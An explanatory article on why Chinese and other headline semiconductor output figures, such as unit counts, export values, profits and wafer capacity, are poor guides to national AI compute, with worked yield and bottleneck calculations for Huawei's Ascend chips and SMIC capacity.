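# Why headline semiconductor output figures mislead estimates of national AI compute

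## What is national AI compute, and what is a semiconductor output figure?

National AI compute is the computing capacity a country has for training and running large AI models. Analysts express it in operations per second, summed across the specialised processors that do this work. A headline output figure is a published national total for semiconductors, such as the number of chips made, the number of silicon wafers that factories began to process, the value of chip exports, or factory capacity. Ministries, statistical offices and trade associations release these totals every month or quarter, and news reports often link them to AI.

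A country's chip output can rise while its share of the world's AI compute falls. Chinese factories made 484.3 billion integrated circuits (chips) in 2025, 10.9% more than the year before, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year and that their share had been falling. Their total compute may still have grown, since buyers elsewhere were adding chips very fast, but a reader who had only the output figure would have wrongly guessed that China's share was rising. Knowing which public figures track AI compute matters for policy, because American export controls on chips and chipmaking machines depend on a judgement of how much compute China could deploy without imports.

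### From wafer to data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a finished processor built for AI work. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides its manufacture into design, fabrication and packaging. Design comes first and takes a year or longer. A company such as Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, designs the circuit for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as 7 nm or 3 nm. Newer nodes fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area.

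A fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across for advanced chips. Each wafer that enters production is one wafer start, and the industry usually states a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. Machines deposit a layer of material, project a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etch part of it away, repeating this over hundreds of steps. The wafer stays whole throughout, so wafer starts measure silicon area, and the number of chips per wafer depends on the size of each chip.

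The patterned wafer then usually goes to a different plant, which cuts it into rectangles called dies. Dust, drift in the machines and other faults spoil some dies, and the share that work is called the yield. Larger dies are more likely to be spoiled because each has more area where a defect can fall. This matters for AI because an accelerator's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, tends to be very large, sometimes close to the single-die limit of roughly 850 mm².

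Testers discard the bad dies, and packaging joins the good ones to memory. Most leading accelerators depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies on top of one another. The HBM sits beside the logic die on an interposer, a slab usually made of silicon, with dense copper wiring that moves data between them quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, calls its version of this process CoWoS. Its package for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, puts six stacks of HBM around one logic die, though most versions ship with only five active. Nvidia's later Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies to eight stacks. Some packages also fail, so packaging has its own yield, and every finished chip is tested a final time at extreme temperatures and voltages.

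Workers then mount the accelerator on a board, put the board in a server, and install the server in a rack in a data centre. The accelerator adds to anyone's compute only once the data centre has power and the machines are running.

Counting chips along this chain is hard because people use the word "chip" loosely, as Epoch AI points out in a study of the Chinese company Huawei. It can mean a single die or the complete packaged device. One Blackwell accelerator contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks, each stack made of several dies. Counting dies when they are cut would therefore give dozens of units for each finished accelerator.

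### What the headline figures count

The semiconductor output figure readers see most often is the unit count. China's National Bureau of Statistics compiles one, which TrendForce's *China* (2025), a page from a market research firm, describes as the total number of integrated circuits produced in a period. The page adds that a higher volume generally indicates a robust and expanding industry. The latest number, in Global Times' *China's electronics manufacturing revenue rises 21.4% as AI demand supports growth* (2026), is 497.6 billion units for January to October 2026, up 23% from a year earlier and equal to over 1.6 billion a day. Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*, reported that annual output rose from 108.72 billion units in 2015 to 484.28 billion in 2025, and attributed the rise to new capacity in memory, packaging and mature-node chips, which are made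 with older technology.

Money totals are nearly as common. Worldwide chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.1% in three months, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data reported by Chen (2026) in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*. The value of China's chip exports, in yuan, rose 88.7% in the first half of 2026, which Xinhua attributed to strong global demand for AI in *China's export of integrated circuit expands 88.7 pct in H1* (2026). A value can rise because factories ship more or because prices go up, and the total alone does not separate the two. Export figures also count chips that left the country, so they are a poor guide to the compute that stayed. The remaining headline figure is factory capacity in wafer starts per month, which news reports often give as a national total that combines old and new nodes.

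AI accelerators make up a tiny fraction of these totals. Phones, cars, washing machines, chargers and industrial equipment all use chips, most of them small and cheap. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produced 800,000 of its Ascend accelerators and Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators. Huawei's total equals about one in 600,000 of China's 484 billion integrated circuits, so its output could have doubled or stopped without visibly changing the national count. Even if Chinese factories had also made all of Nvidia's accelerators, the share would have been only about one in 90,000.

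The most advanced wafers are a much narrower category, and even there only a minority are used for AI chips. In a study of supply constraints, Epoch AI estimated that the world's fabs produced between 3.2 and 3.5 million wafers at the 3 to 5 nm nodes for chips produced in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used about 12% of them, or roughly 400,000 wafers. The rest went to other products, mainly phone and computer processors.

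### Four meanings of "national AI compute"

How much AI compute a country has depends on whether "has" means makes, hosts, owns or can use.

Of the meanings of national AI compute, what a country makes is the closest to an output figure, but it is hard to pin down because accelerators cross borders during production. American firms design most of the leading chips. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, one firm performs close to 90% of the advanced packaging that current accelerators require, and three firms supply essentially all the high-bandwidth memory. The packaging firm is TSMC in Taiwan, and two of the memory makers are South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Even the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown cited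 by Epoch AI. Whether China "made" that accelerator depends on whether "made" refers to its design, its silicon or its final assembly.

The AI compute located in a country is housed in data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large connected data centres. Of these, 132 have AI accelerators, and they are in just 33 countries, 24 of which have equipment suited to training. The count leaves out companies' private clusters. Many governments care about location because it brings a facility under their law. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes how India's data centre policy and the European Commission's plans for AI both treat domestic data centres as a safeguard. The safeguard is incomplete, because American and Chinese law can both oblige a company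 to hand over data stored anywhere in the world.

Counting compute by owner gives yet another distribution. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five big American data-centre companies known as hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, a chip's computing speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which lets analysts add different chips together. Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so China's share of just over 5% comes to a little more than a million. The Chinese figure covers chips that Epoch AI infers went to companies based in mainland China, and it leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

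The compute a company uses can differ greatly from what it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent it from cloud companies. It estimates OpenAI's compute in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI was thus probably using more compute than all Chinese companies together owned, despite owning almost none itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that rents it out, which suits a study of who controls the hardware but badly understates how much compute the tenant can use.

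The four meanings give different answers in one small case. Morales's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway. The data centre belongs to Nscale, a British company, and the nominal customer was a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. An American company designed the chips and a Taiwanese one fabricated them. They count as Norwegian by location, British by owner and Chinese by use. Chinese output figures do not include them. Two thousand accelerators are few compared with a stock of a million H100-equivalents, but the practice extends beyond this contract. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models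 in Southeast Asian data centres.

A paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), uses slightly different categories. It separates the compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms that sell the accelerators inside them. The seller matters because a country may host and own plenty of compute that a foreign supplier could stop renewing. The best meaning to use depends on the purpose. The compute a country's developers use is the closest guide to what they can train this year. Domestic production matters more for estimating what they could still do a few years into an embargo, because foreign data-centre owners can end leases and foreign vendors can stop shipping.

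### Stock, flow and the binding constraint

The compute a country has at a given date is a stock, which builds up over years and shrinks as old machines retire. The chips it makes or acquires during a month or a year are a flow. Units produced, wafers started and export values are also flows, and factory capacity limits a flow. In AI, the stock is unusually close in size to recent flows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that growth has been so rapid that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

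Silicon processed today also takes more than half a year to add to national AI compute. Fabs make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. Installation then adds weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that, with a one-quarter lag between sale and operation, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

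The binding constraint is the input that runs out first and so sets total output. Suppose a country makes an accelerator that, like Blackwell, uses two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and that no units are lost to packaging failures.

| Input | Supply in a year | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working logic dies | 2,000,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| HBM stacks | 4,000,000 | 8 | 500,000 |
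| Packaging slots | 600,000 | 1 | 600,000 |

The country makes 500,000 accelerators because it has only enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for that many. If it builds new fabs and doubles its supply of logic dies, its wafer starts and headline capacity rise, but it still makes 500,000 accelerators. If it raises its HBM supply by half, it has enough memory for 750,000, but output rises only to 600,000 because packaging capacity limits it.

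In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply, measured by value, but only 12% of advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. The inference is indirect but reasonable, because AI firms could still hope to outbid phone makers for wafers, whereas other buyers had hardly any packaging or memory left for them to take. The main constraint can also change over time. Epoch AI judges that HBM limits Huawei's production in 2026, but expects the weaker performance of each Huawei chip to become the larger handicap from about 2028. A memory figure that tracks Huawei's compute well today may therefore track it poorly in two years.

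## Why can national chip output soar while AI compute barely moves?

China's unit count is an even worse guide to AI accelerator output than wafer capacity, because it gives every finished chip the same weight, whatever its type. Cheap chips therefore almost entirely determine whether the total rises or falls.

### What the bureau counts

China's National Bureau of Statistics (2024) counts integrated circuit output in finished pieces, already cut from the wafer and packaged, and excludes the wafers themselves. It gave this definition to a member of the public who asked in August 2024 what one "piece" meant and whether pieces differed in area, size or function. The bureau's examples include logic, memory and analog chips, sensors, smart-card chips and the chips in electronic tags, but it did not address area or function. Under this definition, a tag chip adds one to the national total and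 so, presumably, does an accelerator with a logic die of 800 mm².

The figures come from a monthly survey that skips January. It covers industrial firms with at least 20 million yuan in annual revenue from their main business, according to the notes in the bureau's *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026*. Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026) converts that threshold to about $3 million, which is low enough to include any significant chip factory.

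The total includes output from foreign-owned plants in China, so a chip that Samsung finishes there counts as Chinese. The bureau's reporting rules, which Shanghai's statistics office (2024) reprinted for local firms, cover industrial companies of every registration type, including foreign-invested ones, and count firms where they operate. The bureau's annual release, *National Economy Pushed Forward with Innovation-led and High-quality Development* (2026), also gives a growth rate for firms with foreign, Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan investors as part of the same surveyed industry. Under the Shanghai edition of the rules, arms manufacturers report only their civilian and dual-use products, so the total probably excludes purely military chips.

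The bureau has not said explicitly whether it counts chips that a Chinese plant packages around foreign silicon. Its wording suggests that it does, since the test is whether a finished, packaged circuit comes out. But in the same monthly releases, the bureau notes that another indicator, export delivery value, includes goods made from foreign-supplied materials, and it gives no such note for circuits. If these chips do count, an Ascend 910C that Huawei's suppliers assembled in China around TSMC dies adds as much to the total as a chip made entirely in China. A wafer that a Chinese fab processed and sent abroad for packaging would presumably add nothing.

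It is also unclear which firm reports a chip that several firms worked on, and how many units that chip counts as. Many chip companies own no factory and pay others to fabricate and package their designs. A memory stack might be counted once when its maker sells it and again as part of an accelerator. The bureau removes duplicate output within some company groups that operate in several regions, but it has published no rule for chips that pass between unrelated firms. The industry notes in its statistical yearbook define revenue, profit and the surveyed firms but don't mention circuits. The monthly table has a single line for integrated circuits, not broken down by product, process node or owner.

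### How fast the count has grown

Chip output grew 10.9% in 2025, according to the bureau's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*, and the growth rate roughly doubled the next year. In *Industrial Production Operation in April 2026*, the bureau reported output of 177.0 billion circuits for the first four months, up 24.7%, and in its June release it reported 279.8 billion for the first half, up 23.1%. October's output was 21.9% higher than a year earlier, according to 新华网's *10月份工业经济总体平稳* (2026). The industry ministry's ten-month total of 497.6 billion already exceeds output for all of 2025.

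These growth rates do not match the totals that the bureau published a year earlier. DBnomics' *Integrated Circuits*, an archived copy of the bureau's series, gives a 2024 total of 451.4 billion. *Industrial Production Operation in October 2025* gives 386.6 billion for the first ten months of 2025, and *China's integrated circuit production reaches a historic high* (2025), by the minerals consultancy Project Blue, cites a bureau figure of 45.1 billion for June 2025. The comparison below sets each total against the one for the same period a year later.

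| Period compared | Earlier total, as then published (billion) | Later total (billion) | Growth between the two totals | Growth the bureau or ministry published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 451.4 | 484.3 | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | 45.1 | 51.7 | 14.6% | 18.8% |
| January–October 2025 to January–October 2026 | 386.6 | 497.6 | 28.7% | 23% |

The bureau explains that the surveyed firms change each year as firms open, close or cross the revenue threshold, and that it also removes duplicates it has found. To keep its growth rates consistent, it compares this year's output with a recalculated figure for last year, which it does not publish in the monthly table. The published rate is therefore a better guide to growth than a rate calculated from the published levels, which can be higher or lower. Long comparisons of published levels, such as the rise from 108.72 billion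 in 2015 that Wang reported, mix industry growth with changes in which firms report.

China.org.cn's *China's integrated circuit output rises 23.1% in first half* (2026) credits the latest growth to the AI boom, through demand for high-performance computing and memory chips. That may well be right, but the bureau's table is not enough to confirm it. Even if AI demand caused the rise, the extra chips could be memory for servers anywhere in the world.

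### How small a share accelerators are

Chinese vendors shipped about 1.65 million accelerator cards, the circuit boards that carry AI chips, in 2025. Chinese factories made 484.3 billion integrated circuits that year, so vendors shipped roughly 3.4 cards for every million circuits made.

Output grew 10.9% to 484.3 billion circuits, which implies a base of 436.7 billion and an increase of about 47.6 billion, nearly 29,000 times the number of accelerator cards shipped that year. Measured from the 2024 total in the archived series, the increase was 32.9 billion, or about 20,000 times the number of cards. The difference between the two estimates, which comes only from how the bureau recalculated its base, is almost 9,000 times the number of cards.

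If Chinese vendors had shipped 3.3 million cards instead of 1.65 million, with everything else unchanged, total chip output would have been 0.00034% higher. The bureau publishes output in units of 100 million pieces, and the extra cards come to about one-sixtieth of a unit, so the published total would almost certainly have stayed at 4,843. The growth rate would also have stayed at 10.9%, because raising it by a tenth of a percentage point takes around 437 million more circuits, or 265 times the number of cards shipped.

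Uncertainty about what the bureau counts as a chip makes little difference to the comparison. Even if it counted every die inside an accelerator separately, and each card held 50 of them, the year's shipments would amount to 82.5 million pieces, less than one unit in the last digit the bureau publishes.

A growing supply of ordinary chips helps AI a little, because data centres need them to regulate power, control fans and manage storage. But these chips are cheap and many factories make them, so their supply is not what limits AI compute.

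### Why export values and profits mislead too

Export values at least weight chips by price, so an accelerator counts for more than a tag chip, and they have risen much faster than the unit count. Caixin's *Chips Drive China's Electronics Exports* (2026) reports that China exported $201.9 billion of integrated circuits in 2025, up 26.8% from 2024 and the first annual total above $200 billion. China Economic Net's *What China's January-October Data Says About its Growth* (2026) reports that exports rose 137.1% to $39.59 billion in October 2026 alone, about a fifth of the 2025 total.

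Unit output rose 21.9% that October. If the number of chips exported grew at the same rate, the average exported chip was worth nearly twice as much as a year before. Higher prices or a shift towards more expensive products can cause this without any new capacity to make AI chips. The hypothetical country below exports only memory chips and $0.50 control chips.

| Case | Control chips | Memory chips | Chips exported | Export value |
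|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 million at $5 | 110 million | $100 million |
| Memory price rises | 100 million | 10 million at $12 | 110 million | $170 million |
| Factories shift to memory | 80 million | 20 million at $5 | 100 million | $140 million |

Export value rises 70% in the second case and 40% in the third, where the country ships fewer chips. The country makes no accelerators in any of these cases. Memory prices swing widely with shortages, so memory is a likely cause of much of China's jump.

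Some of the exported value did not originate in China. AMD, Intel, Micron and Samsung make certain components in China, according to the digest that accompanies Caixin's article, and those components either go abroad for further processing or into products that Chinese factories assemble for export. Customs offices record the full price of a shipment, so a plant that imports a die for $90, packages it for $10 and ships it out adds $100 to chip exports. Chip exports can also rise when a phone maker moves assembly from China to Vietnam, because Chinese chips that used to leave the country inside finished phones are then counted as chip exports, even if the factories that make them have not changed. In 2025 China's smartphone exports fell 7.7% by volume while its electronics exports to Vietnam rose 51.1%.

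Profits are an even less direct measure. China's larger electronics manufacturers earned 1.125 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, 101% more than a year earlier, while their revenue rose 21.4% to 16.8 trillion yuan. These are industry ministry figures, reported by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 in *前10月规上电子信息制造业营收同比增长21.4%* (2026). The ten-month profit was about 50% more than the 750.9 billion yuan that CGTN gave for all of 2025.

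Profit can double this easily because it was a small part of sales. The ministry's growth rates imply that firms kept about 4 yuan of every 100 yuan of revenue as profit in the same months of 2025 and 6.7 yuan in 2026. At the 2025 margin, a 4% price rise with no change in costs or volume would double profit. If the margin had stayed the same, revenue growth would have raised profits by only about 120 billion yuan. The other 445 billion or so, nearly four-fifths of the increase, came from wider margins, which depend on prices, costs and product mix.

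The category is also far broader than chips. Profits rose 410% in computer manufacturing and 200% in computer peripherals, according to Global Times, which also quoted the bureau's chief industrial statistician, Yu Weining, on how growing computing needs were supporting makers of memory chips and related equipment. Those profits are evidence that AI demand has reached Chinese factories, but they don't show whether the memory chips ended up in Chinese or American data centres. China's industrial plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to raise the revenue of major electronics manufacturers above 30 trillion yuan a year, and separately calls for a substantial expansion of computing capacity.

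Taiwan publishes a production index rather than a headline count of pieces. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported that output of electronic components there rose 24.39% in the year to September 2025, and an official at the economics ministry's statistics department attributed the growth in electronics partly to AI demand. That explanation is more plausible in Taiwan because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. But the index measures what Taiwanese factories produce, much of which goes to data centres elsewhere.

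### What the series tracks well

The unit count is a reasonable measure of mature-node chipmaking, which produces most Chinese chips. The consultancy Project Blue defines mature nodes as those above 28 nm and links the record output of June 2025 to China's rapid expansion of mature-node capacity. It estimates that China made about 20% of the world's chips in 2025. The count is useful to a government worried that cheap Chinese chips could drive its own mature-node producers out of business. It also helps in judging whether Chinese factories could keep carmakers and appliance makers supplied during a trade dispute, because these buyers need large numbers of ordinary chips, and a shortage of one cheap controller can stop an assembly line.

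The series also responds to slumps in consumer demand. Yuan (2023), in *MIIT: China's IC output declines by 1.4%*, reported that output fell 1.4% in the first eight months of 2023, to 221.4 billion circuits, while smartphone production fell 7.5%. Worldwide spending on AI chips was surging at the time. The count was therefore a roughly accurate sign of phone demand that year but a very misleading sign of AI investment.

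Chip output is less closely tied to Chinese assembly lines in 2026. In the first half of the year circuit output rose 23.1%, while smartphone production was flat, personal computer production fell 11.6% and car production fell 3.9%. Production of electric and other new energy vehicles grew 6.0% and that of industrial robots 28.0%, but rising exports probably explain more of the difference. Output therefore overstates how many circuits reach Chinese carmakers and appliance makers, and subtracting exports does not solve the problem. China exported 175.6 billion circuits in the first eight months of 2023, which would leave 45.8 billion of that period's output at home, but the export count comes from the customs administration, which uses a different word for its unit. When someone asked the statistics bureau in 2024 how the two units differed, it explained only its own and referred questions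 about trade data to other departments.

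## How many AI chips does a wafer yield?

Factory capacity is a better starting point than the unit count, but the same area of silicon can yield very different products. At a plausible defect rate for an advanced Chinese fab, one 300 mm wafer yields about 320 working phone processors, enough working dies for 25 of Huawei's current AI chips, or enough for 7 of its previous model. A wafer made on an older node becomes car controllers or power chips, not AI chips.

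### Splitting capacity by node

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could process about 1.097 million wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon, a chip industry website. The company counts in 8-inch equivalents, but advanced fabs use 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so its capacity equals about 488,000 of the larger wafers. Estimates of how many of these are at 7 nm or below range from under 20,000 to 60,000 a month, or roughly 4% to 12% of the total.

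Growth in the total is just as hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reported that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expected to add about 40,000 wafers a month during 2026, but that some equipment might sit idle because SMIC had not yet been able to buy the other tools needed to use it. Tom's Hardware expected the additions to go mainly to older nodes. AI demand can itself cause growth at those nodes. According to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026), SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in mid-2026 and was considering more equipment because demand for mature-node chips that support AI processors had exceeded its expectations.

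Old nodes dominate elsewhere too. SMM's *Semiconductor capacity will exceed 10 million wafers by 2028* reports a forecast by the industry association SEMI that the world's 300 mm fabs will reach 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028, with only 1.4 million at 7 nm or below. The split is easier to estimate for Taiwan than for China because TSMC publishes its revenue by node every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to get the number of advanced wafers. Analysts of SMIC have relied on equipment purchases and conversations with people in the industry, and their estimates differ widely.

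In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a series of figures for SMIC that they called conservative. About a month later, *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025) reported a much lower forecast from the bank, without specifying whether it covered SMIC or all of China. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei gave a still lower number based on unnamed sources, as summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Reuters reported that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, had also begun making 7 nm-class chips, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. SemiWiki quotes the largest figure, from December 2024, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington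 think tank, attributed to industry sources.

| Origin of the estimate | Wafers a month | Date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000, then 60,000, then 80,000 | End of 2025, 2026, 2027 | SMIC, 7 nm and below |
| Morgan Stanley | 22,000, then 42,000 | 2025, 2026 | 7 nm and below, maker unclear |
| Nikkei | Under 20,000 | February 2026 | China, 7 nm and 5 nm |
| UBS | 30,000 to 50,000 | 2025 | China, reportedly 28/22 nm and below |
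| CSIS's industry sources | 85,000 | December 2024 | SMIC's lithography tools, 14 nm and below |
| Reuters | Several thousand | End of 2026 | Hua Hong, 7 nm |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The CSIS figure is the number of wafers SMIC's lithography machines could process if nothing else limited production, and it includes the 14 nm line. SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, while Nikkei's sources described current output, so both could be roughly right if SMIC had installed machines it could not yet run at full speed. Zhao's remark about idle equipment makes that plausible, but a gap of more than two to one probably also reflects real disagreement.

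UBS's note refers to "combined capacity expansion of multiple 'advanced' fabs" of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers in 2025. Tom's Hardware treated this figure as the capacity China already had, but the wording could equally mean the capacity that fabs added during the year. If it does, the figure isn't directly comparable with Nikkei's number, which is for total capacity.

### From wafers to working dies

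A wafer is round and dies are rectangular, so some silicon at the edge goes to waste. The usual approximation for the number of whole dies that fit is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives a first count, and subtracting πd/√(2A) removes the partial dies around the rim. For the 665 mm² die in Huawei's Ascend 910C, the first count is 106, and subtracting 26 for the rim leaves 80. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that Morgan Stanley used 78 for the same die.

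The simplest estimate of how many of those dies work is the Poisson formula:

yield = exp(−A × D)

D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. If defects occur randomly and independently, the formula gives the probability that a die has none. Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so a 50% yield falls to 25%.

In one example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a 137 mm² die. This implies a defect density of −ln(0.70)/137 per mm², or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The results below apply the same density to the dies in Huawei's AI chips, the 910C of 2025 and the 950 of 2026.

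| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies that fit | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Two-die chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 | n/a |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| Die near the size limit | 800 | 64 | 12% | 8 | 4 |

Both Ascend chips combine two logic dies in one package. Testers reject bad dies before packaging, so any two good dies from the wafer can be paired. If Huawei's suppliers paired dies without testing them first, only about 3% of 910C pairs would work.

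A wafer yields about three and a half times as many Huawei 950s as 910Cs, although the 950 contains only 40% less logic silicon. The 950's dies are smaller, so more fit on a wafer and twice as large a share of them work. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies as it moved from TSMC-made dies to SMIC-made ones.

The 35% estimate for the 950 assumes that the two chips have the same defect density, so it may be too high. Epoch AI places the 950 on N+3, SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process, and new processes usually start with more defects. The Poisson formula, however, underestimates yield because real defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die spoil only that die. A common alternative, yield = (1 + AD/α)^(−α), accounts for clustering. With α set to 3, a moderate degree of clustering, the same 70% phone-chip yield implies 24% for the 910C's die instead of 18%, and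 39% for the 950's instead of 35%.

### Why the theoretical ceiling is so high

SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC at the end of 2025 is 45,000 advanced wafers a month, or 540,000 a year. If every wafer carried Ascend dies at the yields above, SMIC could supply 3.8 million 910Cs or 13.6 million 950s. At 60,000 wafers a month, the ceiling rises to 5.1 million or 18.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The ceiling was therefore nearly five times output in 2025 and, at 60,000 wafers a month, between three and twelve times output in 2026. The 2025 gap understates the method's error, because many of the dies in that year's chips came from Taiwan.

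News reports have presented such ceilings as forecasts. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* combined two figures from CSIS's sources, a 20% yield and a target of 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, to get 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month. The multiplication is correct, but the result, 4.8 million a year, is six times what Huawei made in 2025.

Patel and colleagues wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would let SMIC produce millions of Ascend dies per month, which is impossible. Only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm² fit on 20,000 wafers, and at 18% yield about 280,000 of them would work. The claim would hold if it said millions of dies per year.

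Most of the gap between ceiling and output comes from how SMIC allocates its advanced capacity. SMIC also makes phone processors on its advanced lines, and Patel and colleagues explain that only a fairly small share of capacity goes to Ascend dies because small mobile chips make better business sense when yields are poor. A wafer yields 321 good phone processors or 14 good 910C dies, so each Ascend die has to earn about 23 times as much as a phone processor for the two wafers to earn the same. Morgan Stanley estimated that SMIC would process 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025 and 18,000 at best by 2027. At seven chips a wafer, 7,000 wafers a month would yield about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs a year, compared with the ceiling of 3.8 million.

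Huawei also competes with other chipmakers for the share of wafers that goes to AI chips. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe that capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill on China's attempt to replace Nvidia. One rival, Cambricon, aims to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

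The allocation can change quickly without new capacity. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could make fewer phone chips with little strategic harm, since the Chinese phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi still get theirs from TSMC. They also believe that Huawei gets server processors and network switches from TSMC, which frees wafers at SMIC. If SMIC moved another 7,000 wafers a month from phones to AI, its AI allocation would be double Morgan Stanley's 2025 figure, but its reported capacity would not change.

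Forecasters with similar information about the fabs have disagreed sharply about this share. JP Morgan expected Chinese fabs to make 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei in 2025, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough for a million two-die 910Cs and almost half a million older, single-die 910Bs, or nearly 2.5 million dies in total. At 14 good dies per wafer, JP Morgan's forecast requires about 3,700 wafers a month and SemiAnalysis's about 14,700. Both are well within SMIC's estimated advanced capacity, so knowing that capacity exactly would not show which forecast was better.

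Packaging causes further losses. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites the CSIS estimate that about 75% of 910Cs survive it, and Epoch AI assumes 80%. At 75%, each wafer yields five 910Cs instead of seven, or 19 Ascend 950s instead of 25. Huawei also doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory to finish every chip it could get logic dies for.

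Huawei needs only a small part of the advanced capacity to produce its estimated output of AI chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.07 million 950-series chips and 430,000 910Cs. At the yields in the table and 75% packaging survival, these would take about 137,000 wafers, or 11,500 a month, less than a fifth of the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis projected. The 910Cs would make up 29% of the chips but use almost 60% of the wafers. The true need is probably smaller, because some 910Cs may use dies that Huawei already had in stock.

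Announced wafer capacity is therefore a poor guide to AI chip output. SMIC added about 8,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity in the second quarter of 2026. If all of it makes mature-node chips, it adds no accelerators, but if all of it makes Ascend 950 dies, it could supply up to 2.4 million chips a year before packaging losses, three times Huawei's total output in 2025.

### Where the yield estimates come from

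Four estimates of SMIC's yield recur in the press, and none is an official SMIC count of good and bad dies. CSIS's figure of 20% for Ascend dies comes from unnamed sources. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites Mizuho analyst Vijay Rakesh's estimate of about 30% for the 910C. Morgan Stanley estimated a 30% yield for the 910B in 2025 and expected 70% by 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, the Financial Times reported that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's.

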